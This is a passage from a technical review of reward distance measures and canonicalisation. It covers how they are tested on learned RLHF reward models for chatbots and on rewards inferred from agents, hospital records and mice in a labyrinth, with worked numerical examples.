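Most of these tests come from the researchers who proposed the measures, and the choice of test affects which measure does best. Random rewards that vary with the next state favor VAL, and reward models that are wrong about impossible moves favor DARD. The teams overlap somewhat, since Gleave also co-wrote STARC, and the Mirage test shows that researchers sometimes look for failures in their own measure. Still, EPIC and DARD perform almost equally in one team's random environments and very differently in another team's Reacher, so neither result reliably predicts how they will compare in a new environment.

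The learned rewards were also trained on unusually good data. In PointMaze, the preference model trained on five million time steps cut into five-step trajectories, with every comparison labeled correctly using the true reward. People could not compare a million trajectories, and they would sometimes contradict themselves. AIRL trained on 100,000 time steps from an expert that was itself trained on the true reward. Inconsistent human labels and small datasets could produce different kinds of errors, and a distance that works well with the errors in these simulations might not work well with those.

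The tests with learned rewards measure how far each one is from the true reward, not how far apart two inferred rewards are. By the triangle inequality, the regression and preference models in PointMaze are at most 0.036 + 0.069 = 0.105 apart with random coverage, because both are close to the true reward. The two AIRL models are 0.572 and 0.776 from the true reward, so they could be anywhere from 0.204 to 1 apart. If the distance were 0.204, someone who saw only that number might conclude that the two versions of the method had found roughly the same goal, even though policies trained on either reward do badly in both mazes.

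## Reward models trained on human preferences for language models

In the simulations, researchers wrote the true reward themselves, but chatbot developers can only infer it from people's opinions. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The developers then train the chatbot, which is the policy, to give answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

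Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people choose answer y₁ over y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A reward model's fit to preference data depends only on the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x therefore doesn't change the fit.

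### Centring scores within each prompt

A chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt faces a single-step decision process. As in the one-state examples, shaping can only add the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, and S'-redistribution changes nothing. The behaviour-neutral changes are therefore adding a separate constant for each prompt and multiplying all rewards by one positive number. Using a different positive multiplier for each prompt would keep the best answers the same, but it would change the policy ordering by changing how much a mistake on one prompt matters relative to a mistake on another.

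Canonicalising then means centring the scores within each prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write this as

C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

where Y is an answer to x from the policy that produced the training data.

Comparing raw scores without this step can give the wrong result. Suppose two reward models score two answers to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1, answer A | Prompt 1, answer B | Prompt 2, answer A | Prompt 2, answer B |
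|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Over all four answers, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.98, which gives a Pearson distance of only 0.10. The correlation is high only because both models score answers to the second prompt about 10 points higher. Once the scores are centred within each prompt, model 1 gives 0.5 to each answer A and −0.5 to each answer B, and model 2 does the reverse. The correlation is then −1 and the distance is 1, which matches the models' opposite choices on both prompts.

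Raw correlation can also understate how much two models agree. If a third model's scores are 11 and 10 for the first prompt and 1 and 0 for the second, its raw correlation with model 1 is −0.98, although the two models' centred scores are identical.

Lee and colleagues prove that a small error in the centred scores limits regret. As with EPIC's bound, the guarantee depends on coverage. Both the truly best answer and the answer with the highest learned score must appear reasonably often in the training data.

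### Why scale matters under regularisation

Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, typically the chatbot as it was before RLHF. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a closed form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give with β in place of 1/λ:

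π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the constant cancels. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so the scale of the scores doesn't cancel.

For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, A scores 0 and B scores 1, and λ is 1. The best policy then gives B 23% of the time. If B scores 5 instead, the best policy gives B 94% of the time. EPIC and STARC assign these two rewards a distance of zero. But under the first reward, after subtracting the penalty, the first policy is worth 0.16, the reference model 0.10 and the second policy −1.02, so by this measure training on the rescaled reward is worse than not training at all.

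Substituting the closed form into the objective shows that the regret of any policy π is λ KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy. Regret is zero only if π and π* are identical. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, two rewards have the same best policy only when they differ by a constant for each prompt. The two diners who agreed about their favourite dish had zero regret without a penalty, but adding one would make their disagreement about the other dishes cause regret, as would a difference in scale.

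For a fixed penalty, it therefore makes sense to compare centred scores without dividing by their size. A scale-free distance is suitable if the developer adjusts λ for each reward model, or limits the KL divergence instead of penalising it. It is also suitable for best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

An experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, suggests how much regularisation can matter. They trained chatbots to write stories with online DPO. In this method, a judge picks the better of two new stories, and each update makes the chosen one more likely relative to the reference model. A coefficient β plays the role of λ. With the same type of training judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the chatbot's best rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, based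 on head-to-head comparisons by a separate, larger judge.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as people do. Accuracy compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for that prompt doesn't change it, but it doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are.

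In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each model in turn as the "golden" reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained one policy on the golden reward and another on the copy, then measured the second policy's improvement under the golden reward as a share of the first's. This is close to measuring regret between two inferred rewards in both directions.

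The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty. They also tried other measures with five answers per prompt. For PPO, the Pearson correlation between the two models' scores predicted the result with a coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.67 for accuracy on the same answers. Gap sizes therefore added almost nothing in this test, possibly because randomly flipped labels produce similar kinds of errors in every model.

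Wen and colleagues also worked out the case where a learned score is the golden score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Accuracy would then determine how the two scores relate. At 75% accuracy, their correlation would be 0.71, and each extra point of learned score would correspond to half a point of golden score on average. The real models did not follow this pattern closely. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the golden score sometimes kept rising as optimisation increased and sometimes fell.

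*RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests whether reward models pick the correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. In 17 PPO training runs, however, policies did about equally well with any reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5, provided that it shared the policy's lineage and training prompts. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than use the finished model.

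More recent work has found similar gaps:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better chatbot. Training on a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.
- In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of reward models that write out their reasoning had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy had little chance to do well here, because all the models were between 73% and 76% accurate.
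- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO, which was still better than the two benchmarks it competed against.

Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can produce a worse chatbot. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, using a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But chatbots trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher best Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. One reasoning judge also produced a better chatbot when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

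The golden judge in that study was itself a verdict-only model, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, which is close to chance. The high ratings also didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side had the same opening line.

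### The optimum and the speed of learning

Accuracy can also fail to predict results because training usually stops long before the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates how fast a policy improves to reward variance, the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the current policy's answers to one prompt. If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same score, a small change in their probabilities hardly changes the expected reward, so the policy improves slowly.

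The training time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make training this slow, because a ranking doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards.

In the main experiment, another reward model served as a proxy for the true reward, and the policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. One of the seven rewards was the true reward with the differences between answers' scores compressed but the order of the answers unchanged. The table shows four of the seven, normalised to a common scale.

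| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy and 0.94 for the average of variance and a combined accuracy measure. These correlations come from a few rewards, and including the squeezed one lowers the correlation for accuracy.

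The advantage of the learned rewards was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the learned rewards were used, and could start to fall. Reward variance therefore helps to predict early progress, but accuracy is a better predictor of where training eventually leads. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which involves no gradual learning.

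Like shaping, rescaling a reward can change how fast a policy learns. Without a KL penalty, dividing every score by 10 leaves the optimum unchanged but makes each gradient ten times smaller. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, correct for this by subtracting the mean score of the sampled answers to each prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. When Raychev and colleagues used GRPO to train their reasoning judges, they added a bonus that doubled the reward for correct verdicts on some prompts, but the division cancelled the bonus almost exactly. Dividing separately for each prompt also changes how much weight each prompt gets in training, which a behaviour-neutral change never does.

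Speed also depends on the starting policy, because different policies give different answers and so produce different variances. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model varied between language models. A reward distance that doesn't depend on the policy cannot predict this variation.

### Reward models trained on the same data

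For each of three tasks and three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, combining five seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) with five for fine-tuning on the task. Accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But in summarisation and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

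The reward models' rankings of five summaries written by a chatbot during RLHF became less correlated as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models that agreed on the original data disagreed more about the new summaries that optimisation produced. A reward distance computed before RLHF would therefore have understated the later disagreement.

Other researchers have compared the scores themselves. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data, all built on one frozen language model. Their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4. This alone is weak evidence of disagreement, because each model might have added a different constant to its scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) addresses this by also comparing the gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected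 answers. The gaps still varied across its ten models, though much less on reasoning questions.

The choice of starting model has a more systematic effect. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher than those built on Meta's Llama did, and words about achievement and freedom lower. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, and the models' top answers were variations of "Love" and "Freedom" respectively. The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

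These comparisons show how the reward models rank words, but not what policies they would train. The formula for the regularised optimum gives a rough idea of the effect on policy. In the trained chatbot, the log odds of "Freedom" over "Love" equal the reference model's log odds plus the difference in reward score divided by λ. Christian and colleagues found that Llama's word probabilities lean towards freedom and Gemma's towards love. Building the reward model and the chatbot from the same family, as *RewardBench 2* recommends based on its PPO results, would therefore add two biases in the same direction.

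## Rewards inferred from agents, people and animals when no true reward is known

Researchers who infer rewards from mice or from people playing a game have no true reward to compare the results with, but they know whose behaviour each reward came from. If a reward distance works, two rewards inferred from the same individual should usually be closer together than two rewards inferred from individuals who behave differently.

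### Recognising agents by their rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD this way in seven domains. They collected many sets of trajectories from each agent and inferred a reward from each set. They labelled 70% of the rewards with the agent they came from, then used nearest neighbours to give each remaining reward the most common label among the labelled rewards closest to it. They did this 200 times with SRRD, EPIC, DARD and a baseline called DIRECT, which is the Pearson distance between rewards without canonicalisation.

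In Gridworld and Bouncing Balls, the agents were ten programs that chose each direction with fixed probabilities. Drone Combat and StarCraft II each had ten types of team, with different abilities or tactics. The other domains used recorded data. Human players of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge fell into three groups by score. Robomimic contains demonstrations of robot manipulation by one expert person, a mixture of people or a machine. Nyanhongo and colleagues took 409 patients in five disease groups from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV.

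They inferred rewards with three methods:

- Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward whose policy matches the agent's average behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible.
- AIRL is the adversarial method from the PointMaze experiments.
- Preferential-trajectory IRL (PTIRL) looks for a reward under which the agent's own trajectories earn more than those of other agents.

The table shows the percentage of rewards that each distance classified correctly, averaged over the three methods.

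| Domain | Classes | DIRECT | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 10 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Bouncing Balls | 10 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| Drone Combat | 10 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 82.9 |
| StarCraft II | 10 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Robomimic | 3 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | 5 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 61.5 |

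SRRD had the highest average in every domain. Across all domains and methods, the averages were 68.4% for DIRECT, 71.3% for both EPIC and DARD, and 74.5% for SRRD. Canonicalisation helped, but the raw rewards identified most agents without it. This may be because one algorithm inferred all the rewards in each comparison, and so tended to pick similar members of each set of compatible rewards. Rewards from different algorithms would probably be harder to compare without canonicalisation.

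SRRD's average lead over the next best distance was 3.2 points with inferred rewards and 4.8 points with hand-written rewards, to which Nyanhongo and colleagues had mostly added random shaping. They suggest that inferred rewards also differ in ways other than shaping, and none of these distances removes those other differences.

The choice of inference method sometimes affected accuracy more than the choice of distance. In Bouncing Balls, the classifier using SRRD correctly labeled 49.9% of the maximum entropy rewards and 72.4% of the PTIRL rewards. However, PTIRL builds each reward to separate one agent from the others, so a researcher must already know which trajectories came from other agents. That is part of what the classifier is meant to determine.

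The hospital result is weaker than it looks because one disease group contains 187 of the 409 patients. If the rewards were divided in the same proportions, always guessing that group would be correct 46% of the time. The recorded actions are procedures and prescriptions, so the rewards describe how hospitals treat different kinds of patients, not what individual clinicians want.

Nyanhongo and colleagues did not compare policies or measure regret in this experiment. They do prove a regret bound for SRRD, but it has the same form as EPIC's with a factor of 32 instead of 16, so it is even looser. In Gridworld, optimal-policy regret might have classified the agents badly. Three of the ten agents favour the same direction, one choosing it 85% of the time and the other two 55%. If the best policy under all three inferred rewards is always to move that way, the regret between them is zero. Counting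 the agents' moves would probably have told them apart.

The experiment also had more data per agent than most studies of people or animals. The four simulated domains had 100 sets of trajectories for each agent, and the classifier used at least ten neighbours to classify each reward. This only required rewards from the same agent to be relatively close. A researcher with one reward per person has to judge whether a particular distance is large, and classification accuracy doesn't provide a threshold for that.

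### Trusting the largest cluster

When several methods or datasets produce different estimates of one reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest trusting the larger clusters of similar estimates. They also suggest that an analyst could study one member of a cluster with interpretability methods and use EPIC's regret bound to get some guarantee about the others.

An error that the methods share can make a cluster look more reliable than it is. Suppose the true canonical reward has a variance of 1, and every method adds the same error, also with a variance of 1, plus its own independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Any two estimates then have a correlation of 2/2.25 = 0.89, so they are 0.24 apart. But each estimate's correlation with the true reward is only 1/√2.25 = 0.67, which is a distance of 0.41. Adding more methods with the same error enlarges the cluster without bringing its members closer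 to the true reward.

Reward models can share an error because they were built on the same starting model. For example, Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma shared a preference for words about relationships. If many developers used Gemma, these models might form the largest cluster regardless of what users wanted.

When the rewards come from different people, the largest cluster instead contains the most common preferences, and someone outside it may simply have unusual tastes.

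### Several analyses of the same mice

Mouse navigation is a practical example because several groups have inferred rewards from the same recordings. The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, in which Rosenberg and colleagues let mice move freely for a night through a dark labyrinth that branches like a tree and has 127 nodes. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not thirsty.

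Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, pooled the thirsty mice's data and inferred rewards that changed over time. Pooling gives the method more data but hides differences between individuals. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore analysed each mouse separately, using an average of 15,000 recorded moves per mouse. In their model, a mouse switches between a few internal states, each with a reward map that gives every node a value. The mouse acts optimally for the current map, apart from some noise.

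Jha and colleagues judged the model by held-out likelihood, the probability it gives to moves it was not fitted to, which typically stopped improving at three maps. All ten mice had a map that favoured the water port, although they typically used that map less than half the time. The remaining maps split the mice into two clusters. Mice in one cluster had two distinct patterns of exploration, while the others had one main pattern and used their third map only occasionally.

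Comparing maps directly is more reasonable here than usual, because shaping can only add a constant to them. The rewards depend only on the mouse's location, and the mouse can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring node. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which depends on s alone only if Φ is the same at s and all its neighbours, and therefore throughout the labyrinth. Jha and colleagues remove the constant by setting the lowest value in each map to zero.

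The comparison still assumes that, within each internal state, only location matters to a mouse. The water port does not fit this assumption well, because a mouse that has just drunk there gets no water if it returns within 90 seconds. Jha and colleagues also chose the discount, from 0.6 to 0.9, by held-out likelihood. If the discount differed between mice, it could account for some of the differences between their maps.

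Other analyses of these recordings report different kinds of agreement:

- *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) covers both the thirsty and the non-thirsty mice. Its method predicts held-out moves better than an earlier one in both groups. The groups are compared through descriptions of their inferred policies, which are labelled "thirsty" and "tired" for one group and "exploring" and "tired" for the other.
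- *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) covers the ten thirsty mice and also uses held-out likelihood. It shows the preferred action at each node for three states, which correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring.
- Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, compare reward maps by Pearson correlation. Their "ground truth" maps are themselves inferred, and they justify using them on the grounds that the resulting policies closely match the mice's behaviour.

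Wang and colleagues compared their own maps and the "ground truth" with an idealised set of maps, in which, for example, only the water port is rewarding to a thirsty mouse. Both had a correlation of about 0.4 with the idealised set, and Wang and colleagues concluded that their maps matched the prominent part of the "ground truth". This doesn't follow, because two maps that each have a correlation of 0.4 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.68 to 1. Their rewards can also depend on actions, so shaping could change the correlations without changing behaviour.

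The analyses agree that the thirsty mice sought water, and the experimenters had restricted the mice's water, which independently supports this. The analyses agree less about the rest of the behaviour. Jha and colleagues' maps show different patterns of exploration, whereas *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* has one state for exploring and one for going home.

Held-out likelihood may not show which description is better. Rosenberg and colleagues' best models of the mice's choices leave about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for a random choice among three directions. When choices are this unpredictable, quite different reward maps could predict them about equally well.

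None of these comparisons measures how much return one mouse would lose, under its own inferred reward, by following another's policy. In a labyrinth with 127 nodes and known connections, this loss would be easy to calculate by exact planning. It could show whether mice in the two exploration clusters want incompatible things or whether their inferred rewards differ only in details that hardly affect the return.

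*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks rewards inferred from mice's spontaneous behaviour against their recorded dopamine levels. Earlier work had found that a simulated agent rewarded with the dopamine signal reproduced the mice's behaviour. Rewards inferred by ordinary methods, which give each reward one fixed value, correlated moderately with dopamine. The correlation was highest for a method that inferred a skewed distribution of rewards. Earlier findings about dopamine motivated the choice of a skewed distribution, so the test is not fully independent.

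### The distance between two estimates of one reward

Rosenberg and colleagues found that recent moves affected the next turn in much the same way in every mouse, with parameters varying by only a few percent. This is compatible with the two clusters, because mice with the same turning habits could still prefer different places. But some of the differences between the maps could be noise from the inference.

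An analyst can estimate this noise by splitting one individual's data in half, inferring a reward from each half, and using the distance between the two rewards as a noise floor. The distance between two individuals' rewards is evidence that their preferences differ only if it is clearly above that floor.

Suppose one person's canonical reward has a variance of 1 across moves, and each half of her data gives an estimate of it with independent noise of variance 0.25. The noise doesn't affect the covariance between the estimates, which is still 1, but it raises the variance of each to 1.25. Therefore

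ρ = 1/1.25 = 0.8

distance = √((1 − 0.8)/2) ≈ 0.32.

An analyst should then expect a distance of 0.32 between the estimated rewards of two people who want exactly the same things, if the estimates are equally noisy.

Regret between the same two estimates can be zero. Suppose the person chooses among ten dishes, one worth 3 and the other nine worth −1/3 each, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that an estimate ranks one of the other nine first is about one in 100,000, so the two estimates almost always have the same top dish. If two dishes were tied far ahead of the rest, their order would depend on the noise, and the two estimates would rank different dishes first about half the time. The noise floor for regret therefore has to be measured separately, on the same halves.

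The floor can also be used to correct a distance for noise. If the correlation between two people's estimates is 0.6, and each person's halves have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between their actual rewards is about 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the distance falls from 0.45 to 0.35.

The comparison has to use equal amounts of data, because estimates from all of a person's data are less noisy than estimates from half of it. If doubling the data halves the noise variance, the floor in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.24. An analyst who found a distance of 0.28 between two people using all their data, but compared it with the half-data floor of 0.32, would wrongly dismiss the difference as noise. It is simpler to compare half of one person's data with half of the other's.

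In practice, the floor can be much higher than in this example. Nyanhongo and colleagues used AIRL to infer a reward from an agent that mostly moved diagonally across a 15 × 15 grid. They took pairs of samples from the same reward, shaped them, and measured the distance between them. Depending on how they collected the samples, SRRD gave distances from 0.56 to 0.64, and EPIC and DARD gave distances from 0.63 to 0.70. Even with every feasible move included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58. In that setting, a distance of 0.6 between rewards inferred from two people would be no evidence that their rewards differed.

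Canonicalisation removes shaping but not noise. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added heavy random noise to shaped rewards in another grid, SRRD, EPIC and DARD performed about the same as DIRECT.

How the analyst splits the data also matters. A thirsty mouse may want water less after drinking, and it learns its way around during the first part of the night. Jha and colleagues left out the first 20 minutes for this reason. Differences between an early half and a late half would therefore reflect both noise and real changes in the mouse's behaviour. Assigning alternate stretches of the night to each half balances slow changes. The stretches should be fairly long because neighbouring moves are not independent evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) points out that animals choose according to their history as well as their current state.

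A low noise floor doesn't show that either reward is right, because both halves go through the same algorithm and share its errors.

### When the task leaves little to disagree about

Low regret between the rewards inferred for two people can also mislead, because the task may offer only one sensible course of action. The thirsty mice had a single source of water, so two mice that both seek it will have nearly the same best policy, even if their rewards for the other dead ends differ.

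A similar problem could affect a comparison of two doctors. Suppose each of 100 patients could get one of two treatments. For 95 patients, the choice is obvious, and both doctors value the right treatment at 1 and the wrong one at 0. For the other five, the doctors prefer opposite treatments, and each values the preferred one at 1 and the other at 0. If the first doctor copied the second's choices, her average return would fall from 1 to 0.95, a normalised regret of 5%. With each patient's values centred, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9 and the distance is 0.22.

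For the five contested patients alone, the regret is 100% and the distance is 1. In the full set, noise would make the disagreement even harder to see. With the noise from the earlier example, the correlation would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the measured distance would be 0.37, only slightly above the floor of 0.32.

Reporting the contested cases separately would show the disagreement. If the records contain no such cases, neither measure can show the disagreement, and the analyst needs data from situations where reasonable people choose differently.

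It also helps to compare this regret with the regret between individuals known to have different goals, such as the thirsty mice and the ten that were not thirsty. If two thirsty mice lose 2% by swapping policies, and a thirsty mouse loses 60% by following the policy of a non-thirsty one, the low figure is evidence that the thirsty mice share a goal. If the second loss is also 2%, the labyrinth hardly distinguishes between the goals of thirsty and non-thirsty mice.
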